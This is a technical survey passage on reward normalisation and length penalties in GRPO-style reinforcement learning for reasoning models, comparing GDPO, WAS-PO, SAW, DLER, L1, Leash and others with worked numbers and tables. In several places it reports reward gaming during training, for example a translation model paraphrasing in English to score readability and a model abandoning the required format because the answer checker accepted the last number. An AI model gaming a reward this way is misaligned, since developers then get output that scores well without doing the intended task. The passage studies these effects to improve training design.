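The table works this out for two values of λ, with brevity again defined as 1 minus the share of a 10,000-token budget.

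| Tokens | Brevity | Advantage, λ = 0.2 | Advantage, λ = 0.01 | No division, λ = 0.2 | No division, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | +1.07 | +1.07 | +0.04 | +0.002 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | +0.53 | +0.53 | +0.02 | +0.001 |
| 3,000 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 0.4 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −0.06 | −0.003 |

With division by the group's standard deviation, cutting λ to a twentieth doesn't change the advantages. The longest rollout still gets −1.60 even though it is correct, which is almost as strong a push as the −1.73 that a wrong rollout gets in a group with three right ones.

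The value of λ affects the advantages again when one answer in the group is wrong. If the 3,000-token rollout is wrong, the advantages of the shortest and longest correct rollouts differ by 0.23 when λ is 0.2 and by 0.01 when λ is 0.01. In the all-correct group, they differ by 2.67 for both values of λ.

The balance between correctness and length therefore depends on how often the model succeeds. With eight rollouts per group, all eight are correct in 0.4% of groups if the model solves the problem half the time, and in 43% if it solves it 90% of the time. As accuracy rises during training, more groups reward only brevity, even though λ stays the same. All-wrong groups have a similar effect if the length term also applies to wrong answers, because they train the model to give shorter wrong answers.

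The cancellation isn't quite exact, because implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note this in *APR*, where they derive the cancellation for a penalty on the text a model writes after it first reaches its answer. If ε is 0.0001, the length term in the table has 95% of its full strength when λ is 0.01 and 65% when λ is 0.001.

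The coefficient still matters in groups with both right and wrong answers. In a test with GRPO, Chang and colleagues compared penalties of 0.0002 and 0.0005 per redundant token. The smaller penalty gave 4.0% higher accuracy but a 4.4% smaller reduction in length.

One remedy is to discard uniform groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, updates the model only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) also filters out groups in which every rollout has the maximum reward. But filtering removes the problems a model always solves, which are probably the ones on which it could most safely write less. It also keeps nearly uniform groups. When 15 of 16 rollouts are correct, a correct answer of above-average length can still get a negative advantage, a reversal discussed in a later section.

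Chang and colleagues found that DAPO took 50 steps to shorten responses as much as GRPO did in 600. They credit this mainly to DAPO's separate penalty for overlong responses, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of filtering.

### Dropping the division

Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages stay proportional to λ, as the last two columns of the table show. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the standard deviation as the main difference between these algorithms.

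When correctness is the only reward, dividing by the standard deviation mostly changes how much each problem counts. According to *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), the division multiplies a group's weight by 1/√(η(1 − η)), where η is the model's success rate on the problem. That factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division shrinks the advantages by nearly a factor of 3 in a group of eight with one correct answer, and by up to a factor of 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

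The effect on accuracy can be small. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, training a model of about one billion parameters with each of four GRPO variants gave average accuracies between 0.497 and 0.537. Runs of the same variant differed by up to 0.018.

The choice can matter much more when there is a second criterion. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model that can zoom in on parts of an image, with a penalty of 0.05 for each zoom that didn't help it answer. When every answer in a group is correct and no zoom helped, ordinary GRPO cancels the size of that penalty just as it cancels λ, so a penalty of 0.0005 would have had almost the same effect.

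To fix this, they divided only the correctness part by its standard deviation. They subtracted the mean from the penalty but didn't rescale it, so one extra unhelpful zoom always lowered the advantage by 0.05. They also set the penalty to zero when every rollout was wrong.

The resulting model averaged 76.1% on seven benchmarks. With the whole reward normalised together, the average was 64.5%, slightly below the 65.0% from before reinforcement learning, and on one benchmark the model zoomed only 0.78 times per question instead of 1.78. Only the first version had a minimum value for the correctness standard deviation, so Peng and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to normalisation. The result is still what the algebra predicts, with a small penalty suppressing a tool that the model needed.

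### Influence is weight times spread

A criterion affects the advantages only as far as the rollouts in a group differ on it, and a uniform group is the extreme case. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards with equal weights, the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the second reward almost completely determines the update despite the equal weights.

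In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward. Under GRPO, the average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model paraphrased the source in simple English instead of translating it into Japanese, and received a readability score of 0.99.

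Dr. GRPO drops GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, but this doesn't fix the trade-off. GRPO divides every advantage in a group by the same number, so removing the division leaves the proportions between the rewards unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues instead normalised each reward separately before adding them. As scored by a judge model, the resulting translations beat the original model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 42.6% for Dr. GRPO and 35.6% for GRPO.

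### Distinctions that the sum loses

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA arrived at nearly the same method in January 2026, starting from a different problem. In their example, there are two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and the first rollout gets neither reward. If the second gets one reward, the totals are (0, 1), and if it gets both, they are (0, 2). GRPO converts both pairs to the same advantages, (−0.71, +0.71), so training pushes the model no harder towards a response that meets both criteria than towards one that meets only one.

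Their remedy, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), first applies GRPO's formula to each reward separately to get one advantage per reward. It then adds these with the chosen weights, as w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ and so on. In the example, (0, 1) still gives (−0.71, +0.71) at this point, but (0, 2) gives (−1.41, +1.41). Finally, GDPO normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this last step, some runs failed to converge.

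GDPO also prevents λ from cancelling, because it multiplies the length advantage by λ after dividing by the standard deviation. In an all-correct group the correctness advantage is zero, so with λ at 0.2 the longest rollout in the table would get an advantage of −0.32 instead of −1.60.

Dropping the division also separates the two cases, giving them advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues object that, with more rollouts or more rewards, the number of distinct advantages is only slightly higher than with GRPO and far lower than with GDPO.

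However, more distinct advantage values aren't always an improvement. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to image captions with continuous scores. When precision and coverage have equal weights, GRPO gives a caption that scores 0.9 for precision and 0.5 for coverage the same advantage as one with the scores reversed. They consider this a loss of information and report better captions with separate normalisation. But a developer who chose equal weights has chosen to treat these captions as equally good.

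GDPO's weights are also harder to interpret. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that on each prompt GDPO optimises the raw rewards with weights w_k/σ_k, where σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k among the rollouts for that prompt, so the trade-off between accuracy and brevity varies from one prompt to the next. If all the correct answers to a prompt have nearly the same length, GDPO magnifies the tiny differences in length.

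With equal weights, GDPO gives zero advantages in one of Liu and colleagues' examples, although they state that the advantages are nonzero. In the example, two rollouts earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. The normalised scores for the two rewards are exact opposites, so they add up to zero for each rollout, as under GRPO.

### How GDPO compares with GRPO

The first comparison was in tool calling, where a model has to call the right software function with the right arguments. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps, five times with each algorithm. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.81% accuracy with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted responses was 80.66% with GDPO and 76.33% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 40.87%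 accuracy with GDPO and 39.20% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted responses was 82.23% with GDPO and 81.64% with GRPO.

They also trained the smaller model with GRPO without the standard-deviation division. It reached 29.26% accuracy, but none of its responses had the correct format, which they attribute to unstable training. The reward scales may also have contributed, since the range of the correctness reward was six times that of the format reward, and correctness probably dominated most groups. With the division, when all responses in a group tied on correctness, their format differences would have been scaled up, just as a small length term is. Without it, those groups had much less effect on training.

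GDPO's advantage is less clear in later comparisons on tool calling. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested the same two model sizes on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO was ahead at 1.5 billion parameters, by 33.82% to 32.55%, but behind at 3 billion, by 35.58% to 36.27%. Olaleye and colleagues found that GDPO had higher accuracy than GRPO on held-out problems when there were three rewards, but not when there were two or four.

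Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on mathematics for 500 steps, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives the results on AIME, where the original models exceeded the limit more often than on the other four benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy: before, GRPO, GDPO | Responses over 4,000 tokens: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
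| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both criteria for all three models, but neither algorithm kept the original accuracy. On the other four benchmarks, their accuracies were often within a point of each other, and GRPO's was sometimes higher. The clearest difference was in the smallest model, where GRPO's correctness reward began to decline after about 400 steps and its longest responses grew again, while GDPO continued to improve on both.

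In a coding experiment, the length reward went only to programs that passed every test. GDPO raised the pass rate on the CodeContests benchmark from 63.2% to 65.8% with about the same share of overlong responses. With a third reward for programs that run without errors, both algorithms had a pass rate of 65.6%, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses (15.8% against 19.3%) and fewer programs with errors (2.5% against 3.9%).

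### The easier criterion fills first

Separate normalisation doesn't control how quickly a model learns each criterion. In the mathematics runs, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly full length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. A model can earn the length reward on any problem by stopping early, but it has to solve the problem to earn the correctness reward. GDPO then recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO did.

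Liu and colleagues tried to protect correctness by lowering the weight on length. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with four different length weights. These are the AIME results:

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
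| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the length reward's weight changed the share of overlong responses by less than a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 raised it clearly, and then only to below 5%, compared with 85.6% before training. Accuracy changed somewhat more, at least under GRPO, where it rose by about a point with each cut. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one criterion is much easier to meet than the other. Giving the length reward only for correct answers, which a later section covers, gave them more control.

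The weights may also have been too high. With GRPO and a length weight of 1.0, overlong responses on AIME fell by 83.5 percentage points and accuracy by 5.2. Even at a weight of 0.25, a change of that size adds about 0.21 to the average reward for length and subtracts only 0.05 for accuracy. The two would balance at a weight of roughly 0.06, well below the range tested. Averaged over all five benchmarks, accuracy didn't fall, so any positive weight would have favoured the shorter responses. Training also cut responses off at 8,000 tokens, which probably discouraged long ones even without a length reward. The weight's small effect is therefore partly what we should expect from a weighted sum when a model can satisfy one criterion with little loss on the others.

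It isn't always obvious in advance which criterion will be easy to learn. In a tool-calling run by He and colleagues, the model learned correctness before format, even though format looks like the simpler requirement. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had almost finished rising.

A criterion the model has already learned can still interfere with learning the others. He and colleagues give an example with four rollouts that all score close to 1 on a learned reward, with random variation of 0.03. On a second reward, one rollout shows the first sign of progress with a score of 0.04, and the others score 0. If that rollout is 0.03 below average on the learned reward, its deviations on the two rewards cancel and GRPO gives it an advantage of zero. A rollout that scored above average on the learned reward only by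 chance gets an advantage of +1.63.

GDPO has the same weakness for a different reason. It rescales even meaningless variation to a standard deviation of 1. In a second example, random differences of 0.05 become advantages of ±1.41, close to the +1.73 for real progress, and the lucky rollout again ranks first.

SAW, a method from He and colleagues, recalculates the reward weights for every batch. It weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward on which all rollouts score similarly loses influence. SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% for the smaller model and from 36.27% to 36.35% for the larger. With GDPO, the gains were 0.2 and 1.04 percentage points. SAW alone may not suit a developer who wants correctness to come first, because it would reduce the weight on correctness when most answers are right. To allow for this, developers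 can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities.

Another experiment also supports combining fixed priorities with adjustment during training. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Keeping these weights fixed gave only a limited improvement in accuracy. Average accuracy was 57.4% when the weights started at these values and then adapted to the rewards, and 60.2% when the method also kept pulling them towards their original ratio.

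Unequal fixed weights can backfire. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models learned to produce process models (formal descriptions of workflows). With a 3:1:1 weighting of three quality criteria, a Llama model went from mostly following the modelling rules to mostly breaking them. A Qwen model moved partly in the intended direction, but always with side effects on other criteria. Both models tended to simplify their output, even when the weights favoured something else.

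### Correlated rewards count more than once

The weights have yet another meaning when two rewards tend to rise and fall together. Suppose correctness has weight 1, format has weight 0.5, and their normalised scores have a correlation of 0.8. Whenever a rollout scores well on correctness, it usually scores well on format too, so the sum counts much of the same variation twice. Olaleye and colleagues measure this by the covariance between the weighted sum and each normalised reward, which is the reward's own weight plus the other weights multiplied by their correlations with it:

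- correctness: 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4
- format: 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.3

The developer wanted a ratio of two to one, but the update follows the two rewards almost equally. Such correlations are common because developers often give secondary rewards only when the answer is right. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, the format, length and structure rewards were all zero whenever the correctness score was zero.

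Whether this is a distortion depends on what the weights are for. If they represent the value of each raw reward, correlation needs no correction, and it is right to add the rewards before normalising, as GRPO does. Olaleye and colleagues assume the weights apply to what is distinctive about each reward. Their method, WAS-PO, converts the normalised rewards into uncorrelated components (whitening) before adding them. If Σ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards, A the list of normalised rewards and w the list of weights, the new advantage is w · Σ^(−1/2)A, which is then normalised across the batch. This form of whitening keeps each component as close as possible to its original reward.

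Olaleye and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool calling for 500 steps and compared the average weighted reward during training, with mixed results.

| Rewards | GDPO, training reward | WAS-PO, training reward | GDPO, held-out accuracy | WAS-PO, held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (seven runs) | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 (seven runs) | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
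| 4 (three runs, two with held-out scores) | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three or four rewards, WAS-PO had a higher training reward in every run, by nearly 4% on average, but it didn't improve accuracy on new problems. Besides whitening the rewards, WAS-PO normalises each one over the whole batch instead of within each group, and Olaleye and colleagues didn't test these two changes separately with three or four rewards. They suggest that GDPO may have wasted part of its updates on length. Among responses with a positive correctness score, the length reward only ranged from 0.61 to about 0.76, and GDPO scaled up those small differences to match the other rewards.

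Whitening can also turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the effective weight on the second becomes negative when their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). This never happens when the two weights are equal. For weights of 1 and 0.5 the limit is 0.8, so in the example above whitening would give format no weight, and at any higher correlation it would train the model to break the format.

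This happened in a run on school-level mathematics problems, with weights of 1 for correctness and 0.3 for format. Early in training, the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98, above the limit of 0.55, because nearly all correct answers were also in the right format. Correct answers in the wrong format therefore got the largest advantages. The model could produce them easily because the answer checker also accepted the last number in a response. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at the end, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, accuracy and the average format reward both reached 0.86.

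The actual correlation had dropped to about 0.41 by step 50, but the method used a slowly changing average that was still above the limit, so it kept penalising the format. Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened.

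## How is short reasoning rewarded, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Normalisation affects the strength of a length term, and the term's formula determines which responses it applies to. Formulas differ most in how they treat wrong answers. If a formula rewards short wrong answers, a model can easily gain reward by shortening them, because it has no correctness reward to lose. In the formulas below, c is again correctness (1 or 0), and n is the number of tokens in the response.

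### Scoring length only when the answer is right

Arora and Zanette give each response the reward

c × [1 − α × σ((n − m) / d)]

Here m and d are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct responses to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α at 0.2, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.90. One a standard deviation shorter gets 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.85. Wrong answers get 0 at any length.

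Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy under this reward is still 100% accurate, provided the model can learn to solve every problem with certainty. Real models can't, and accuracy fell slightly in the experiments. With α at 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses on MATH-500 shortened from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. With α at 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 shortened from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2%. These runs didn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. When they added the division, response length fell too fast and accuracy dropped sharply, as we should expect if α cancels.

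Plain truncation is simpler. A correct answer gets 1 if n is at most some limit L, and everything else gets 0. A short wrong answer still gets 0, but so does a correct answer one token over the limit.

Earlier attempts at truncation often lost accuracy. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this loss to the training algorithm rather than the length penalty. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, all 16 answers received a reward of zero on about half of the training problems at first, and later all 16 received a reward of one on nearly 40%. DLER discards both kinds of group. It also normalises advantages over the whole batch, because truncation makes each group's standard deviation noisier. On the 7B DeepSeek model, this normalisation alone raised AIME accuracy by about 3 points for the same number of tokens. DLER also relaxes GRPO's cap on how far one update can raise a token's probability,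 because the cap often blocked updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to change course.

With all three changes, the 7B model's average response on five mathematics benchmarks shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose slightly on every benchmark. In GDPO's runs, which trained the same model with a separate length reward, accuracy on AIME fell. Liu and colleagues then kept the DLER algorithm but replaced truncation with more elaborate length penalties. These produced different combinations of accuracy and length, but none clearly improved on what truncation could reach. Truncation also takes the least compute to train with, since generation can stop at the limit.

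### Scoring the length of wrong answers too

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. Each training prompt ends with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, which they draw at random between 100 and 4,000. Their first reward, L1-Exact, is

c − 0.0003 × |target − n|

The length term applies whether or not the answer is correct, so a wrong answer gets a higher reward the closer its length is to the target. When the target is short, short wrong answers therefore score higher than long ones. A correct answer that misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens scores below a wrong answer that matches it exactly.

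A second reward, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum and multiplies by correctness:

c × clip(α × (target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

"Clip" means values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. A correct answer of exactly the target length gets 0.5, a shorter one gets more, and a wrong answer gets 0.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5B model with L1-Exact for 700 steps and then with L1-Max for 120. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Max scored 46.2% with 720 tokens per response, and L1-Exact scored 41.2% with 758. They also trained the same starting model at the same 4,000-token context without a length target. Compared with that model, L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate and L1-Max was about equal. L1-Exact has to fill its budget even on easy problems, while L1-Max often used half as many tokens. The extra training may also have helped L1-Max.

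Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, tighten the budget during training. Their reward is a weighted sum of correctness, format and a triangular length score, which depends on the current budget B:

- n / B for responses of up to B tokens
- 2 − n / B for responses between B and 2B tokens
- 0 for anything longer

Wrong answers also receive the length score, which is highest when their length exactly matches the budget. A very short wrong answer scores little, at least until the budget itself is short. In the main experiment, the budget started at 256 tokens and fell by 30% three times, to about 87.

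Before training, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 83.55% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with 258 tokens per response. Training with a fixed budget of 87 tokens lowered accuracy to 82.71%, while training with a shrinking budget raised it to 86.20% with 89 tokens. On the harder MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 43.40% with the shrinking budget and 38.80% with the fixed one.

Hammoud and colleagues also tried replacing the triangle's rising side with a full length score for every response within the budget, however short. Averaged over five benchmarks, responses shrank from 135 tokens to 94, but accuracy fell from 57.9% to 55.0%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 30.8%.

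The reward in He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *To Think or Not to Think*, sometimes favours longer reasoning. Their method, CARE, sorts the 16 rollouts for a problem by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is

c + d × n / n_max

where d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. When d is −1, a short wrong answer earns more than a long wrong one, and when d is +1 the reverse is true. A correct answer never scores below a wrong one. If every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong, the halves tie and the length term disappears, so CARE avoids the uniform groups in which GRPO would bring even a tiny length term to full strength.

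CARE beat plain GRPO on both criteria for all three Qwen3 models, on average over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO accuracy | GRPO tokens | CARE accuracy | CARE tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2% | 9,049 | 43.8% | 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 7,767 | 57.4% | 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.6% | 8,371 | 59.6% | 7,707 |

Most of the token saving came from reinforcement learning without a length term. Qwen3-4B used 11,078 tokens before training, and GRPO with no length term removed 3,311 of them, probably in part because training capped reasoning at 6,144 tokens. CARE removed another 860. The sign d that CARE uses is also a noisy estimate. When He and colleagues recomputed d from a random eight of the 16 rollouts, it matched a nonzero d from the full group only about three-quarters of the time.

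### Why some length penalties cause collapse

A model collapses when training shortens its responses so far that it can no longer solve problems. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, attribute collapse mainly to length terms on wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a brevity bonus for correct answers and a separate length term for wrong ones, at weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens. After 1,200 steps, all three runs scored between 62% and 66% with fewer than 1,500 tokens.

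Without the term for wrong answers, one run ended at 84.4% accuracy with 2,255 tokens, but a second run with a different random seed collapsed to 59.6% with 591. All three runs with the term collapsed, compared with one of the two without it, which is weak evidence about the cause. It is also unclear what the experiment tested, because the paper's reward formula penalises short wrong answers while its analysis is based on a penalty for long ones. The second run does show that applying the length term only to correct answers isn't enough to prevent collapse.

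In *Order-Grad*, Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO with the reward c − 0.2 × n/3,072, which penalises every response for its length. They compared this with their method, OrderGrad, which sorts the rewards in a group and lets the developer decide which ranks count. In groups of four, OrderGrad rewarded correctness in the best two responses and penalised length only in the two longest, with twice the weight. The table gives the average share of problems solved on five benchmarks.

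| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in any of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 77.2% |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 42.3% | 77.6% |
| GRPO, all responses penalised | 15.7% | 33.1% |
| OrderGrad, no length penalty | 40.6% | 79.8% |
| OrderGrad, two longest penalised | 40.3% | 77.8% |

The uniform penalty left the model worse than before training, even though its weight of 0.2 is too small to rank any wrong answer above a correct one. Normalisation probably explains much of this, because the model initially failed most problems, so many groups must have contained only wrong answers.

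OrderGrad also penalises wrong answers and divides by the standard deviation, but a response that is already short gains little by becoming shorter. Parmas and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per problem and averaged over every group of four, so the two shortest of the eight are never among the two longest in a group. The comparison with GRPO isn't perfectly controlled, because the methods also reward correctness differently. The two OrderGrad runs allow a cleaner comparison. Between them, the length penalty eliminated extremely long responses and lowered single-attempt accuracy by only 0.3 points.

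A uniform length penalty can also end up making responses longer. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the reward c − n/n_max, responses shortened at first but then grew again, mainly because wrong answers became longer. They suspect that the model had lost some of its ability to finish a valid solution.

### A length limit with an adjustable multiplier

In all of these designs, the developer chooses how much a token costs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, instead choose an average length L and let the training process find the cost. They state the problem as a constraint:

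maximise average correctness, subject to average n / L − 1 ≤ 0

Leash turns this into a reward using a multiplier λ. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and Leash subtracts λ × (n/L − 1) from the score of every response longer than L. It then clips the result to between −1 and 1. Wrong answers already have the minimum score, so their length doesn't affect their reward.

After each update to the model, the multiplier changes according to

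new λ = old λ + η × (average n / L − 1)

where η is a step size, and λ has to stay between 0 and 1. Suppose L is 4,000, η is 0.005 and λ is 0.1, as at the start of one of their runs, and responses average 9,000 tokens. The limit is exceeded by 125%, so λ rises by 0.005 × 1.25 to 0.10625. A correct response of 9,000 tokens now earns 0.867, compared with 0.875 before. If the average later falls to 2,000, each update lowers λ by 0.0025. In the actual run, λ peaked at around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450, when responses averaged roughly 2,000 tokens.

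The smooth trade-off from earlier shows how a constraint differs from a weight and from a ranking. If accuracy is 0.80 − 0.10 s², where s is brevity, then a weight of 0.1 and a limit that requires s to be at least 0.5 lead to the same policy. Now suppose the problems become harder and accuracy falls four times as fast, following 0.80 − 0.40 s². The three rules respond as follows:

| Rule | Brevity on the new curve | Accuracy on the new curve |
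|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.1 on brevity | 0.125 | 0.794 |
| Brevity of at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy first, then brevity | 0 | 0.80 |

With the fixed weight, the model gives up most of the shortening because the lost accuracy now outweighs the reward for brevity. Under the constraint, λ rises to 0.4 and the model stays within the limit, however much accuracy it loses. A length limit therefore gives length priority over correctness until the model meets the limit. A developer who wants correctness to come first should set a minimum accuracy and minimise length subject to it.

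It is uncertain how much the adjustable multiplier helps. On a 1.5B DeepSeek model with a 4,000-token limit, Leash averaged 33.9% accuracy on four mathematics competitions with 5,873 tokens per response, while a fixed λ of 0.1 gave 31.5% with 6,635. But on Qwen3-4B-Thinking with an 8,000-token limit, Leash gave 70.1% and a fixed λ of 0.2 gave 69.9%, with almost identical token counts.

Normalisation may partly explain this. Leash divides by the group's standard deviation, so the multiplier λ cancels when every answer in a group is correct and some exceed the limit. In those groups, λ can remove the penalty by reaching zero but can't otherwise weaken it. The limit also applies only to the average on the training problems, and both models still exceeded it by about half on the competitions.

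### Two stages of training

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, spent about 200,000 GPU hours comparing such choices under the same conditions, mostly on the 1.5B DeepSeek model with a target of 4,000 tokens. They tested four rewards:

- Truncation, as in DLER.
- The reward from Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model. It adds up to 0.2 for the shortest correct answers and subtracts up to 0.2 for the longest. Wrong answers lose up to 0.2 if they are in the longer half of the group's range, so it pays to shorten them.
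- Laser, which adds 0.4 to correct answers under the target length and ignores the length of wrong ones.
- Laser-D, which also gives 0.4 to wrong answers that reach the target length, to encourage exploration.

Training went through the same two stages with all of them. In the first, which Wu and colleagues call length adaptation, the average response length fell quickly from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000, and the model's outputs became less varied. In the second, reasoning refinement, length stayed roughly constant while accuracy recovered or continued to change. A developer who stops training at the end of the first stage could therefore overestimate how much shortening reduces accuracy.

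Wu and colleagues tested models with limits of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and found that the best reward depended on the limit. The Kimi reward did best at 2,000 tokens, where fitting the answer in matters most, but with it, accuracy at 32,000 stagnated or collapsed. With Laser, accuracy at 32,000 first fell and then recovered. Wu and colleagues judged the rewards comparable overall, which agrees with DLER's finding that the shape of the penalty matters less than the rest of the training. They used truncation for the rest of the study.

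The choice of problems mattered more. Training only on problems that the model solved at most half the time led to collapse, because correct answers were too rare to counteract the pressure to be short. Training only on the easier problems was stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about as high as after training on all the problems.

Wu and colleagues also tested leaving some zero-reward responses out of the update. Leaving out all wrong answers made the model collapse. The only remaining contrast was between short and long correct answers, so the model learned to shorten its responses and eventually stopped reasoning. Short wrong answers need to stay in the training data, with a reward of 0, so that the model learns that being short isn't enough. Leaving out only the overlong correct answers raised accuracy but made responses somewhat longer. The best trade-off came from stopping every rollout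 at 4,000 tokens during training, instead of letting it run to 16,000 and then giving it a reward of 0.

### When shortening is free

On AIME 2024, the loss in accuracy depended on the model and the limit. All of these tests allowed about 32,000 tokens per response.

| Model | Method and limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DLER, 4,000 | 29.8% | 34.4% | 16,916 | 3,551 |
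| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Leash, 4,000 | 31.4% | 30.4% | 16,722 | 6,779 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DLER, 4,000 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| Nemotron-8B | DLER, 6,000 | 66.4% | 63.5% | 9,899 | 3,867 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Leash, 12,000 | 80.8% | 79.7% | 19,193 | 14,211 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Leash, 8,000 | 80.8% | 76.6% | 19,193 | 12,086 |

The two DeepSeek models lost little or no accuracy, but they had learned to reason by imitating a larger model and had not yet had reinforcement learning. Further training of any kind probably improved their accuracy somewhat, which would have hidden some of the accuracy lost by shortening their reasoning. The stronger models, which had less to gain from training, lost more accuracy.

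Liu and colleagues blame Nemotron's loss of accuracy on public training data that was too easy for it. They recovered the accuracy by keeping only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaling them to 70%, and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, but it used 5,013 tokens, about 30% more than before the merge.

Accuracy falls faster as the limit tightens. Averaged over four competitions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 1.0 point of accuracy for the first 26% of tokens saved and another 4.5 points for the next 12%. It also lost more on harder tests. With the limit of 8,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on AMC, where the original model scored 93.8%, and by 8.1 points on AIME 2025, where it scored 74.6%. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning on which the original model already used fewer than 5,000 tokens.

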